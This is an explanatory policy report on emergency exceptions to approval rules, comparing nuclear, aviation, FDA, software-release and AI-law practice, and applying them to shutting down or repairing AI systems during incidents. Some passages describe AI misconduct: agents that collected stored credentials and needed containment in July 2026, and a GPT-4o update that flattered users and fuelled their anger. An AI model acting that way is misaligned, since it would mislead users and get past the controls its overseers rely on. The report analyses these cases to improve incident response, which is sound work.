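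The FDA revoked the authorisation quickly once there was good evidence. But the authorisation did little to produce that evidence, because it covered patients outside trials, and doctors can't tell whether those patients would have recovered without the drug. The FDA would have learned more by requiring hospitals, where possible, to use the drug only within a trial.

The vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech went through the same legal route with far better evidence. The companies applied on 20 November 2020. The FDA's outside advisers discussed the application in public on 10 December, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day, 21 days after the companies applied. In a trial of about 43,000 people split into two nearly equal groups, 8 vaccinated people and 162 given a placebo had caught COVID-19, so vaccination had prevented about 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162). The FDA granted full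 approval for people aged 16 and over more than eight months later, on 23 August 2021.

The law didn't require such a large trial. The FDA decided to ask for much more from a vaccine because millions of healthy people would take it, and its requirements included a median of at least two months' follow-up after the last dose. The legal standard, "may be effective", was a weak safeguard by itself, and the protection came mostly from the FDA's own requirements. For the vaccine, the emergency route shortened the official review and the wait for longer-term data, but the companies still had to do the trial.

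### Correcting a medical device first

Makers of medical devices can act against a hazard before they tell the regulator. Under 21 CFR Part 806, a company that repairs, adjusts, relabels or recalls a device to reduce a risk to health must report to the FDA within ten working days of starting. It doesn't have to ask whether it may start. But if the repair changes the device in a way that could significantly affect safety, the company generally needs the FDA's clearance or approval for the change. (Makers of AI devices can agree some changes with the FDA in advance.)

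In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because foam inside them could break down and reach patients' airways. Philips could announce the recall immediately, but the FDA did not authorise its main repair programme, which used a different foam, until about eleven weeks later. Philips also told patients on life-sustaining ventilators not to stop treatment before talking to a doctor, because stopping immediately could be more dangerous for them than the foam.

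FDA inspectors later found evidence that Philips had known about the degrading foam for years before the recall. Philips could have acted at any time without permission, so an emergency exception would not have helped. In a case like this, only a duty to investigate complaints, or a regulator willing to order a recall, can make the company act.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who may act | Trigger | How far | Whom they tell, and when | How normal rules return |
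|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear departure | Plant staff, if a licensed senior operator approves | Public safety requires immediate action and no adequate lawful one is apparent | Reasonable action that breaks the licence | NRC within 1 hour, written report within 60 days | When the immediate need ends |
| Pilot's authority | Pilot in command | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action | Any general flight rule, as far as the emergency requires | Controllers as soon as possible after leaving a clearance, FAA on request | When the emergency ends |
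| Emergency airworthiness directive | Aviation regulator | Unsafe condition too urgent for consultation | The action and aircraft types in the directive | Owners at once, with public comment afterwards | A later directive can replace it |
| Emergency use authorisation | FDA, after the health secretary's declaration | Serious threat and no adequate approved alternative | The product and use that the FDA authorises | Patients and doctors through fact sheets | Full approval, revocation or the end of the declaration |
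| Device correction | Manufacturer | Risk to health from a device | Repair or removal, but not every redesign | FDA within 10 working days | The FDA reviews changes that need approval |

Those who can act soonest have permission for the shortest time. A pilot can act without anyone's agreement, but only during the emergency. An emergency use authorisation can last for years, but the FDA must make several findings before granting one. Reporting deadlines depend on how soon the regulator may need to act. The NRC wants a report within an hour because it may need to help with the reactor, but a regulator can wait ten working days to hear about a repair that is already under way.

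### Stopping and introducing

An approval rule delays two kinds of action. One is stopping something or returning to a state known to be safe. The other is introducing a product or version that nobody has used in those conditions. An emergency exception can be much looser for stopping or returning to a safe state.

One reason is that airlines had already flown with L103+, so regulators knew roughly what to expect when they ordered its return. Nobody had comparable experience of hydroxychloroquine in COVID-19 patients. Mistakenly stopping the use of something is also easier to undo than mistakenly allowing it. If Airbus had suspected the wrong software, there would have been some delays, but airlines could have reinstalled L104 later. Revoking a drug's authorisation can't undo the damage it has already done to a patient's heart.

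Switching off a reactor or a ventilator is not always safe. An exception that lets operators stop a system without prior approval should therefore depend on what state stopping leaves the system in, and on whether the people who rely on it can cope with that state.

In an AI incident, revoking an agent's credentials or cutting its network access is normally a stop. Returning to an earlier model is a retreat if that model worked safely with the same tools and doesn't share the fault. Releasing a retrained model or a new filter is an introduction, even if the company calls it a fix. Sending a second agent to find the first is also an introduction, though a company might be tempted to do it when an incident moves too fast for people to keep up.

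OpenAI took the compromised server offline on 5 July 2026. This stopped a running system, and an emergency exception should cover it. Restarting the evaluations two days later was closer to introducing a new system, because nobody had shown that the rebuilt server would contain the agents.

Sometimes there is no safe version to return to, for example if every version of a model has the same flaw and a hospital can't do without the model. The developer then has to introduce something new quickly, at the risk of causing another outage. The vaccine is the better model for this case. The developer can test the change on the fault in question, release it to a limited group, collect evidence and let the permission expire unless a fuller review confirms it.

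### What AI is missing

The nuclear rule works partly because the NRC licenses the senior operator who approves the departure. The operator has passed the NRC's examinations and can lose the licence for abusing this authority. No comparable licence exists for engineers who stop AI models. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives on-call staff some of the same power, but OpenAI chooses and trains them, and it can reassign anyone who pauses too many experiments. An outside licence would be expensive to set up, but a cheaper substitute might be for companies to name the people with this authority, drill them regularly and protect them from punishment for a reasonable shutdown.

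Most AI developers also have no equivalent of a technical specification. The NRC can tell when a plant has departed from its licence because the licence specifies the number of pumps. An AI company's own policy may state only that staff "may consider" a pause, which gives them no clear limit to depart from or return to.

A known safe state is also harder to find in AI. Loading L103+ removes the faulty version from an aircraft. By contrast, after an AI company restores an older model, attackers may still hold stolen passwords, or a copy of the newer model may still be running elsewhere. Customers may also have built software that fails without the newer model. Companies could prepare for some of this by keeping an earlier version ready to run and testing, before any incident, how customers cope with a switch to it.

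The A320 fix also depended on knowing where the aircraft were. The FAA sent its directive to all known American owners, and the directives identified the faulty computer by its software standard. By contrast, when OpenAI shut down the responsible models in July, it at first missed a checkpoint on its own systems. Nobody has a list of users for a model whose weights anyone can download, so an emergency order to withdraw it would reach only the people the authorities could find.

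Finally, a plant operator with one hour to report knows to call the NRC. EASA notified the FAA of the A320 fault under an existing agreement, and both regulators issued directives the same day. An AI developer in the United States might have to deal with the Commerce Department, its customers' regulators and, if its model is on sale in Europe, the EU's AI Office. Creating a single regulator would take years, but a government could much sooner name one contact point for urgent AI incidents and make it responsible for telling the other authorities.

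## Is it safe to skip review for an urgent software change?

Companies can change most running software, including most AI models, without asking a regulator, and they can shorten their own checks in an emergency. Going back to an earlier version is usually safer than installing something new, as with the A320's software. In two well-documented failures, at the security firm CrowdStrike and the network company Cloudflare, staff sent a change that wasn't urgent through a release process built for speed.

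### Ordinary and emergency changes

An engineer who wants to change a running system normally has a colleague read the new code, runs automated tests on it and then releases it in stages. In a "canary" release, the new version first handles a small share of the traffic, perhaps 10 per cent, while the old version handles the rest. If errors rise, the engineers roll back to the old version. At many companies, a change advisory board must also approve risky changes. The board usually includes people from outside the team that wrote the change.

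An emergency change is an urgent change to a running system, such as one to end an outage or close a security hole, that goes through a shortened review. Procedures vary, but a sensible one keeps a small version of each usual check and postpones the rest.

| Step | Ordinary change | Emergency change |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A colleague, plus a board for risky changes | One or two people who are always on call |
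| Testing | All the usual tests | Does it fix the fault, and does the system still run? |
| Release | In stages over hours or days | In stages over minutes |
| Way back | Written into the plan | Ready before the release starts |
| Full review | Before the release | Within a few days after it |

An urgent change can still be worth releasing in stages, even though this delays the fix for everyone outside the first group. Suppose the change has a 1.5 per cent chance of causing a new outage, and an outage across the whole system would do $10 million of damage. Releasing the change everywhere at once would then cost $150,000 on average. If the company first tries it on 1 per cent of its machines for half an hour, and any fault shows up there, the average cost falls to $1,500. The half-hour delay is worth it unless the original problem is doing more than about $300,000 of damage an hour.

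The damage figures are invented, but the 1.5 per cent comes from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, which analysed over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. About 33,000 were emergency changes. On average 1.5 per cent of those caused a new incident, compared with 1.6 per cent of all changes and 3.8 per cent of major ones, so shortening the review didn't visibly raise the failure rate.

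The comparison probably makes emergency changes look safer than they are. The FCA noted that an incident is often already open when staff make an emergency change, so they may not record a new one if the change goes wrong. Some emergency changes were presumably rollbacks, which should fail less often than new code. Firms also used the label differently. Emergency changes made up 3 to 5 per cent of all changes, but almost 20 per cent at some firms. Those firms' systems may have broken down often (the FCA linked emergency changes to ageing technology), or their staff may have found the emergency route more convenient.

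### Emergency access accounts

An engineer making an urgent change needs access to the system as well as permission. Companies restrict who can access live systems, so many keep emergency accounts or "break glass" procedures that give certain people extra access for urgent repairs. The term "break glass" comes from the glass over a fire alarm.

Such an account bypasses the controls that would normally stop a mistake or a theft, so a company should log every use of it and alert someone else at once. The log lets reviewers check afterwards that there was an emergency and that the engineer did only what it required. During the incident, colleagues also need the log to tell her changes from an intruder's, and they may have to undo hers later. The company has to store the log where she can't edit it. The alert is also needed because an AI agent that found the account's password would have some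 of the widest access in the company. OpenAI's agents collected stored credentials in July 2026.

Emergency access can also be too narrow. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had two big outages in late 2025. In both, its own security controls slowed the repair by keeping staff from the tools they needed, according to *Code Orange* (2025), the plan Cloudflare published afterwards. Companies rarely admit to such delays, so this is useful evidence, though Cloudflare doesn't say how many minutes it lost.

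Some of the tools also depended on the network that had failed. During the November outage, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page used a Cloudflare test to tell people from bots, and that test was down too.

Before the outages, only a handful of people could use Cloudflare's emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built backup ways into 18 key services, and more than 200 staff had practised using its emergency procedures in a drill. With wider access, more people could misuse the emergency routes, so the log is more important.

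### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells a program that runs deep inside customers' computers and watches for attacks. In 2024 the company updated it in two ways. It tested new versions of the program extensively, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The quicker way was "Rapid Response Content", files that specified new patterns of behaviour for the program to look for. CrowdStrike sent these out after an automatic check, without a staged release. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, they hadn't gone through the same internal tests and reviews as software updates.

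At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a file of this kind that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the file at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes the file reached about 8.5 million devices, by Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing it protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but didn't repair those that had crashed. Technicians had to fix many of them by hand. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the Windows machines running the program to be back online.

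CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of file that could refer to 21 pieces of information when the program supplied only 20. In the tests and earlier files, the 21st entry was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never had to read the missing piece. The July file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The automatic check missed the error because it was written as if the program would supply 21 pieces.

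CrowdStrike released the file partly because earlier ones had caused no trouble. But none of those had used the 21st entry, so they were weak evidence that the new file was safe.

CrowdStrike sent the file "as part of regular operations" to gather data on possible new attack techniques, not as an emergency change, so taking a few hours to release it in stages would probably have done customers very little harm. An emergency procedure would at least have required somebody to claim that the file was urgent.

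CrowdStrike now tests each new set of patterns inside the part of the program that reads it. It releases each set to successively larger groups of computers, waiting after each group, and lets customers choose where and when to install it. It also corrected the miscount, made the program check the length of the list before reading it, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

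In December 2025, Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Its engineers began raising the limit on how much of each incoming request its firewall could examine, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They released this urgent change gradually, then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size and decided to turn the tool off (Cloudflare, 2025).

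Cloudflare's engineers made the change with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a misbehaving rule. The switch relied on a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. They used it at 08:47 UTC, and the change reached the whole network within a minute. Websites that accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors. Automatic alerts went off by 08:50, engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and service was back to normal at 09:12.

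So the security fix didn't cause the outage, and releasing it carefully didn't prevent the outage. In its later plan, Cloudflare described the faulty change as urgent too. But by its first account, nobody needed the testing tool at that moment and it didn't affect customers, so there was little reason to switch it off everywhere within a minute.

The engineers followed the standard procedure for the kill switch. Cloudflare had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, then caused an error by trying to record results that didn't exist. This bug had been in the code for years, but only switching off that kind of rule could expose it.

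An AI developer needs a kill switch that works everywhere at once, because most copies of a dangerous agent would keep running while a shutdown was released in stages. The developer should test the switch in advance on every kind of system it may have to stop.

Cloudflare already knew that instant changes to settings were dangerous. On 18 November, an automatic update to its bot-detection software had spread the same way and disrupted the network for about two hours and ten minutes. The company had started working on a way to release settings changes gradually but hadn't finished by 5 December.

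By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most of its internal settings in stages, with automatic rollback if something went wrong. A server that can't read a new settings file now keeps using the last good one where possible. Cloudflare says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected it.

The safety work itself caused an outage on 20 February, which Cloudflare (2026) traced to new code for removing customers' blocks of internet addresses. The company wanted the code to replace a risky manual step with a safer automatic one. Even a change meant to make later changes safer needs testing and staged release.

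### GPT-4o and the testers who had doubts

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI reviewed the update, which wasn't urgent, before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The company chose to rely on the test results and user feedback over the testers' impressions, although none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

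OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had some form of the faulty model for up to five days.

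Cloudflare's alerts went off within three minutes of a bad change, while OpenAI took days to detect that an update had made its model flatter users. Monitors can count the errors a broken server returns, but flattery can look like success. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A trial on a small group catches a fault only if the company measures something that the fault makes worse.

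OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that anyone had to wait for permission to roll back. The company spent a day on the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Editing the prompt was faster because it only meant changing some text, even though the edit was a new fix and the rollback restored a tested version. The rollback was still necessary because the edited prompt removed much, but not all, of the harm.

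OpenAI has since promised to treat faults such as sycophancy and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

### Grok's unreviewed instructions

At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. Grok then began making claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

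xAI did not name the person or explain how they had avoided the review. Outsiders can't tell whether the person used an emergency account, an ordinary account with too much access or some other gap, and they have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised. But even on xAI's account, its rule gave little protection, because a person with the right access could ignore it. Software can enforce such a rule by refusing to save a change until a second person approves it, with a logged emergency account as the only way around.

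xAI promised more checks on employees and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change, as VentureBeat reported. Publication may help outsiders to spot a bad change, but only after xAI has made it, and only if the published text is the one Grok is using.

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare released pattern files and settings with less care than software, although a bad one could do as much damage. An AI company has the same weakness if it reviews new models thoroughly but lets staff edit system prompts freely. A prompt edit can look trivial next to a new model because a system prompt is a few pages of text at most.

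### Do outside approvals prevent failures?

The largest body of research on software change approval suggests that requiring signatures from outside the team does little to prevent failures like these. It comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research programme that surveys people who build and run software.

For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, DORA asked respondents whether significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board, or from a senior manager. Those who said yes were 2.6 times as likely to work in a "low performing" organisation. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be among the best performers.

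The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against boards than it seems. DORA grades organisations on how often they release software, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from a failure and what share of changes fail. The first two measure speed of delivery, so a board could push an organisation toward the bottom group by delaying changes, even if it had no effect on failures. The result on failure rates matters more for emergencies, but it is only a lack of evidence that boards help.

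The survey also has weaknesses that affect both results. DORA recruited its almost 1,000 respondents through email lists, social media and word of mouth, so most were probably already interested in DevOps, a way of working that favours small, frequent releases. DORA quotes a margin of error of 3 per cent, but that assumes a random sample. The respondents described their own organisations at a single point in time, so the survey can't establish what caused what. DORA says that organisations often add approvals after bad releases. A company with a history of outages would then have both a board and a high failure rate, even if the board was helping.

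DORA's founders reported a similar pattern in their 2018 book *Accelerate*. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes their finding that external approvals correlated with slower delivery and recovery but not with the failure rate. The book used surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Similar findings have therefore appeared over several years, though from much the same method each time. DORA has published more reports since 2019, but in June 2026 its guidance on change approval still relied on the 2019 report.

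The FCA's review is a useful check because it used firms' own records of changes and incidents as well as questionnaires. The FCA found that advisory boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes they considered, and that some boards rejected none in 2019. It therefore doubted that the boards were catching much. But a board that rejects nothing can still help if engineers prepare more carefully because they expect questions. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for longer had fewer failures, so the review doesn't support abolishing oversight. Like DORA, the FCA found that small, frequent releases tend to go better than large, rare ones.

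DORA recommends review by a colleague, backed by automated tests, and says the regular process should be fast and reliable enough to use for emergency changes too. A company that achieved this would seldom need an exception. AI developers can probably manage it for prompts, filters and access settings, since a colleague can read ten changed lines in a few minutes. A retrained model is harder to review because nobody can check its billions of numbers by reading them. The company has to test how the model behaves, which takes longer and can still miss problems, as with GPT-4o, which passed most of its tests.

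### Going back or fixing forward

Cloudflare's engineers ended the December outage by restoring a setting they had changed 24 minutes earlier, which they could do without first understanding the bug. A rollback works if the old version was sound and nothing else important has changed, whereas a new fix works only if the engineers are right about the cause and make no new mistakes. One on-call engineer should therefore be able to roll back alone. A second person should review any new fix, and it should be released in stages, even when it is urgent.

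Turning a feature off isn't always a rollback. Cloudflare's network had run for years with the testing tool on, so switching it off put the network into a state that nobody had tried. The same goes for removing one filter or tool from an AI model during an incident. To get the safety of a rollback, an AI company has to restore a whole combination of model, prompt, filters and tools that has worked before.

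Some rollbacks need more thought. If the newer version closed a security hole, going back reopens it. If Cloudflare's engineers had also undone the larger limit on 5 December, some customers might have lost protection against the React flaw while attackers were looking for victims. The newer version may also have stored data in a form that the older one can't read. A bank that returned to last week's software could be unable to read this week's payments. Participants in the FCA's workshops stressed that firms need comprehensive rollback plans and should test them thoroughly beforehand.

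Customers may depend on the model a company wants to withdraw, as they did on Fable 5. An older model may keep their software running but format its answers differently, or do worse at a task that a hospital relies on. If the harm is moderate, as with GPT-4o, the company can return to the old version gradually and warn its customers. If an agent is breaking into other people's computers, the company should stop the agent first and deal with the outages afterwards. If the AI system is a regulated product, the law may also restrict which version the company can restore.

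Shutting a machine down can also destroy evidence. It erases the working memory, which may hold the only record of which passwords an agent had obtained or what it was about to do. Wiping the machine and reinstalling its software erases the disk too. Engineers can often avoid these losses by disconnecting the machine from the network but leaving it running, then copying the memory and disk before they repair anything. Disconnecting it takes seconds and usually needs no more review than a rollback. Wiping it can nearly always wait until someone has confirmed that the copies are complete.

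## Which emergency exceptions does AI law already contain?

Most emergency exceptions in AI law let someone start using an AI system sooner. The law needs few exceptions for containment because it seldom requires a company to get permission before disconnecting an agent or withdrawing a model. During an incident, a company's legal duties to correct a dangerous system immediately and to report quickly usually help more than these exceptions. Approval rules can still delay a repair, though less often than their wording suggests.

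### What applies after the EU's 2026 amendments

The EU AI Act has the most detailed exceptions. The amendments the EU adopted in July 2026 postponed some of the relevant articles and left others unchanged.

| Article | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Urgent use of live face recognition by police | 2 February 2025 |
| 20 | Duty to correct a dangerous system at once | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
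| 26 | Duty to stop using a dangerous system, and police searches of recorded footage | As for Article 20 |
| 43 | New assessment after a substantial modification | 2 August 2026 |
| 46 | Use of a system before its assessment | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Reporting of serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

Articles 43, 46 and 73 formally apply already, but they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 46 is therefore an exception to a requirement that probably nobody has to meet yet.

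AI in machinery, such as a factory robot's safety system, is now regulated separately. The Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, including a duty to report incidents, and these should apply by 2 August 2028.

### Using a system before its assessment

Before anyone sells or uses a high-risk system, it normally needs a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters like accuracy and human oversight. Under SpringLex's text of *Article 46 Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, a national market surveillance authority can authorise a specific system before the assessment is complete, either for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorisation covers one country and lasts for a limited time while the assessment continues.

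The authority can postpone the formal procedure, but it can approve a system only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

Police and civil protection authorities may use the system before requesting authorisation if public security urgently requires it, or if somebody's life or physical safety is in specific and imminent danger. They must then request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard all the results and outputs.

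Suppose a flood cuts off a town, and the emergency service uses an unassessed AI system to rank calls for help. Three days later the authority refuses permission. Staff can delete the rankings, but that won't change which houses the boats visited first. Deletion would do more good in a police investigation, since officers couldn't keep using a match they had deleted. Deletion could also destroy evidence. If a caller drowned after the system ranked him too low, investigators would need that ranking, and Article 46 contains no exception for them.

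Article 46 of the EU AI Act would rarely help anyone contain an AI incident. A ministry that wanted to use an AI tool to find a rogue agent on its network probably wouldn't need the exception, because under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as high-risk safety components of critical infrastructure. Article 46 also doesn't cover medical devices and many other regulated products, which have only the exceptions in their own product laws.

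### Face recognition before a judge agrees

The Act sets firmer time limits for police use of biometric identification. Article 5 generally bans police from using live face recognition to identify people in public places. It allows this only for narrow purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack, and only if national law permits it and a court or independent authority approves each use beforehand.

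In a justified emergency, police may start using the system without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the court refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data, results and outputs. Police may also postpone registering the system in an EU database, but the Act has no similar exception for assessing the system's effects on fundamental rights.

Article 26 covers searches of recorded footage for a suspect or a convicted person. Police may request approval up to 48 hours after starting, and they don't have to show urgency. They need no approval for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the crime. If approval is refused, police must again stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

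Both limits apply only to the request. If police ask 24 hours after switching on the cameras and the court takes three days to answer, police could use face recognition for four days before learning that it was unlawful. This is a weakness, but the rule is still tighter than Article 46, which sets no number of hours for the request.

These exceptions speed up police work, not the response to a faulty AI system. They might matter in an AI incident if police were looking for a person who had directed the agent.

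### Does approval law slow a repair?

Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall its high-risk system if it has reason to think the system breaches the Act, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 20 AI Act Corrective actions and duty of information*. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes. The provider doesn't need anyone's permission to take these steps. Article 26 similarly requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to suspend use if they have reason to think it presents such a risk.

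Article 43 of the EU AI Act could work against this, because it requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current user. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as examples. Retraining a model so that it stops discriminating could easily qualify.

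Article 43 delays only the restart, so the two articles conflict less than they seem to. The provider can disable the system immediately, then assess the repaired version before switching it on. It can also restore the last version that passed, which shouldn't need a new assessment if nothing else has changed.

The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, education and policing. In seven of them, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider carries out the new assessment itself through an internal procedure, without an outside assessor. A well-prepared company could probably complete this for a narrow repair in days, since most of its documents would still be accurate.

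Biometric systems and regulated products such as medical devices can need approval from an outside assessor, called a notified body. Repairs to these systems could wait much longer, especially if many companies need the same few assessors. The amending regulation gives slow progress in setting up national assessment arrangements as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also lets assessors already approved under product law check AI systems during a transition period, which should shorten the queue.

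Article 46 is a possible shortcut for a repaired system, but it may not save time. For example, a provider that has fixed the software that ranks emergency calls could ask the authority for temporary permission to put the new version into service. The authority would then have to conclude that the software complies. Officials who have never seen the software could take longer to do this than the provider would take to complete its own assessment.

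Article 111 may be a bigger problem, because it exempts most high-risk systems that are already on the market when the new rules start. A system loses this exemption if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

A company might start selling software for ranking job applicants in 2026, then discover in 2028 that it marks down people who have taken parental leave. Replacing the model would probably count as a significant design change, so the company would have to meet all the high-risk requirements before releasing the repair. With a small correction to the scores, the company might keep its exemption but leave some of the discrimination in place. The law would thus make the better repair more expensive. While the exemption lasts, the company also has no duty under Article 20 to correct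 the system, though discrimination and data protection law still apply.

Lawmakers could fix this by letting companies make safety repairs without losing the exemption. Companies would then have a reason to call every update a safety repair, so the rule would need to be limited to changes that correct a documented fault.

### Agreeing changes before they are needed

Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning after its release don't count as substantial modifications, and so don't require a new assessment, if the provider set them out at the original assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition of substantial modification also excludes planned changes and doesn't mention learning, so the exception may cover other systems too.

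The United States has a more developed version for medical devices. Since December 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. According to the FDA's guidance on AI devices, the plan should have three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results they must achieve
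- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how those risks will be controlled.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. This advance authorisation covers both the change and the test it must pass.

Suppose tumour-detection software starts missing tumours on images from a new type of scanner, and retraining and testing take 21 days. If the plan covers retraining for new scanners, hospitals can have the repair as soon as testing ends. Without a plan, the manufacturer might need a new clearance. The FDA's usual target for a clearance is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers, so the repair would then take about 111 days.

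Like other advance authorisations, a plan covers only what somebody foresaw. A plan for new scanners would help little if the tumour software turned out to be reading hospital labels printed on the scans instead of the tissue. Similarly, an AI developer could plan to tighten a filter or remove a tool, but it could hardly get advance approval for a fix to a form of deception it doesn't yet know about.

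The FDA has a simpler rule for some unplanned repairs. Under its 2017 guidance, a manufacturer generally doesn't need a new clearance for a software change that only returns a device to its cleared specification or only strengthens cybersecurity. The European rules for AI would benefit from an equally plain statement. A provider must now decide for itself whether a repair "affects" compliance, and a cautious lawyer will tend to assume that it does.

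The American plans are also more trustworthy than many European ones will be, because the FDA reviews each plan before approval. A European provider that assesses itself decides whether its own list of future changes is acceptable. This saves time, but the authorities may not look at the plan until something has gone wrong.

### California asks for publication, not approval

California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require approval for new models or for changes to existing ones.

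The developer may publish the report when it releases the model, so it doesn't have to wait for an official to read the report. The remaining delay is the time needed to assess the risks and write the summary, and a responsible developer would do most of that work anyway.

SB 53 doesn't spell out when a modification becomes substantial. A new filter that leaves the model itself unchanged, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026, probably wouldn't qualify, but a retrained model might. Either way, the law would let a developer release an urgent repair at any time, though if the change was substantial, the developer would have to finish the paperwork by the time of release. A grace period of a day or two for urgent repairs would let developers finish it afterward, with little harm to the public.

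### Waivers for American agencies

US federal agencies have a waiver for their own use of AI. In memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet them.

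Each agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the safeguards for a particular system. The officer must first assess the system's risks in context and find in writing that the safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, track it and review it every year. The agency must also publish a summary of its waivers.

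One official can therefore act quickly. For example, a disaster agency could waive the usual testing to use a damage-mapping tool the morning after an earthquake. OMB would hear about the waiver up to a month later, when the most urgent work might be over.

The ground of "critical agency operations" is broad, and the chief AI officer who applies it is not very independent. The same memorandum makes these officers responsible for promoting their agencies' use of AI, so an officer may be judging a project she supported. OMB can object after it receives the notice, and publication lets Congress and journalists ask questions, but no one outside the agency has to agree beforehand.

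A waiver of this kind mostly helps an agency start or keep using AI, and an agency doesn't need one to switch a system off. A waiver could make an incident worse if the agency used it to keep a suspect system running because too many staff depended on that system. It could help in the rarer case where a safeguard hindered the response, for example if a required human check slowed an automatic system that was blocking fraudulent payments.

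### Reports that can't wait for sign-off

Reporting deadlines override a company's internal approvals in practice. A company may require its chief lawyer to approve every letter to a regulator, but that review doesn't pause the legal deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these reporting duties.

| Rule | Who reports | Shortest deadline | Other deadlines | Applies from |
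|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days, for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 10 days for a death, otherwise 15 | August 2026 on paper |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days, for critical infrastructure | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, longer for other harm | August 2025, voluntary |
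| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days for other critical safety incidents | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | 72 hours | None listed | January 2027 |

The EU AI Act requires providers to report incidents immediately, and its deadlines are only upper limits. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects its system was the cause. A company that waited until day 15 for a senior manager's signature could therefore break the law even though it met the deadline.

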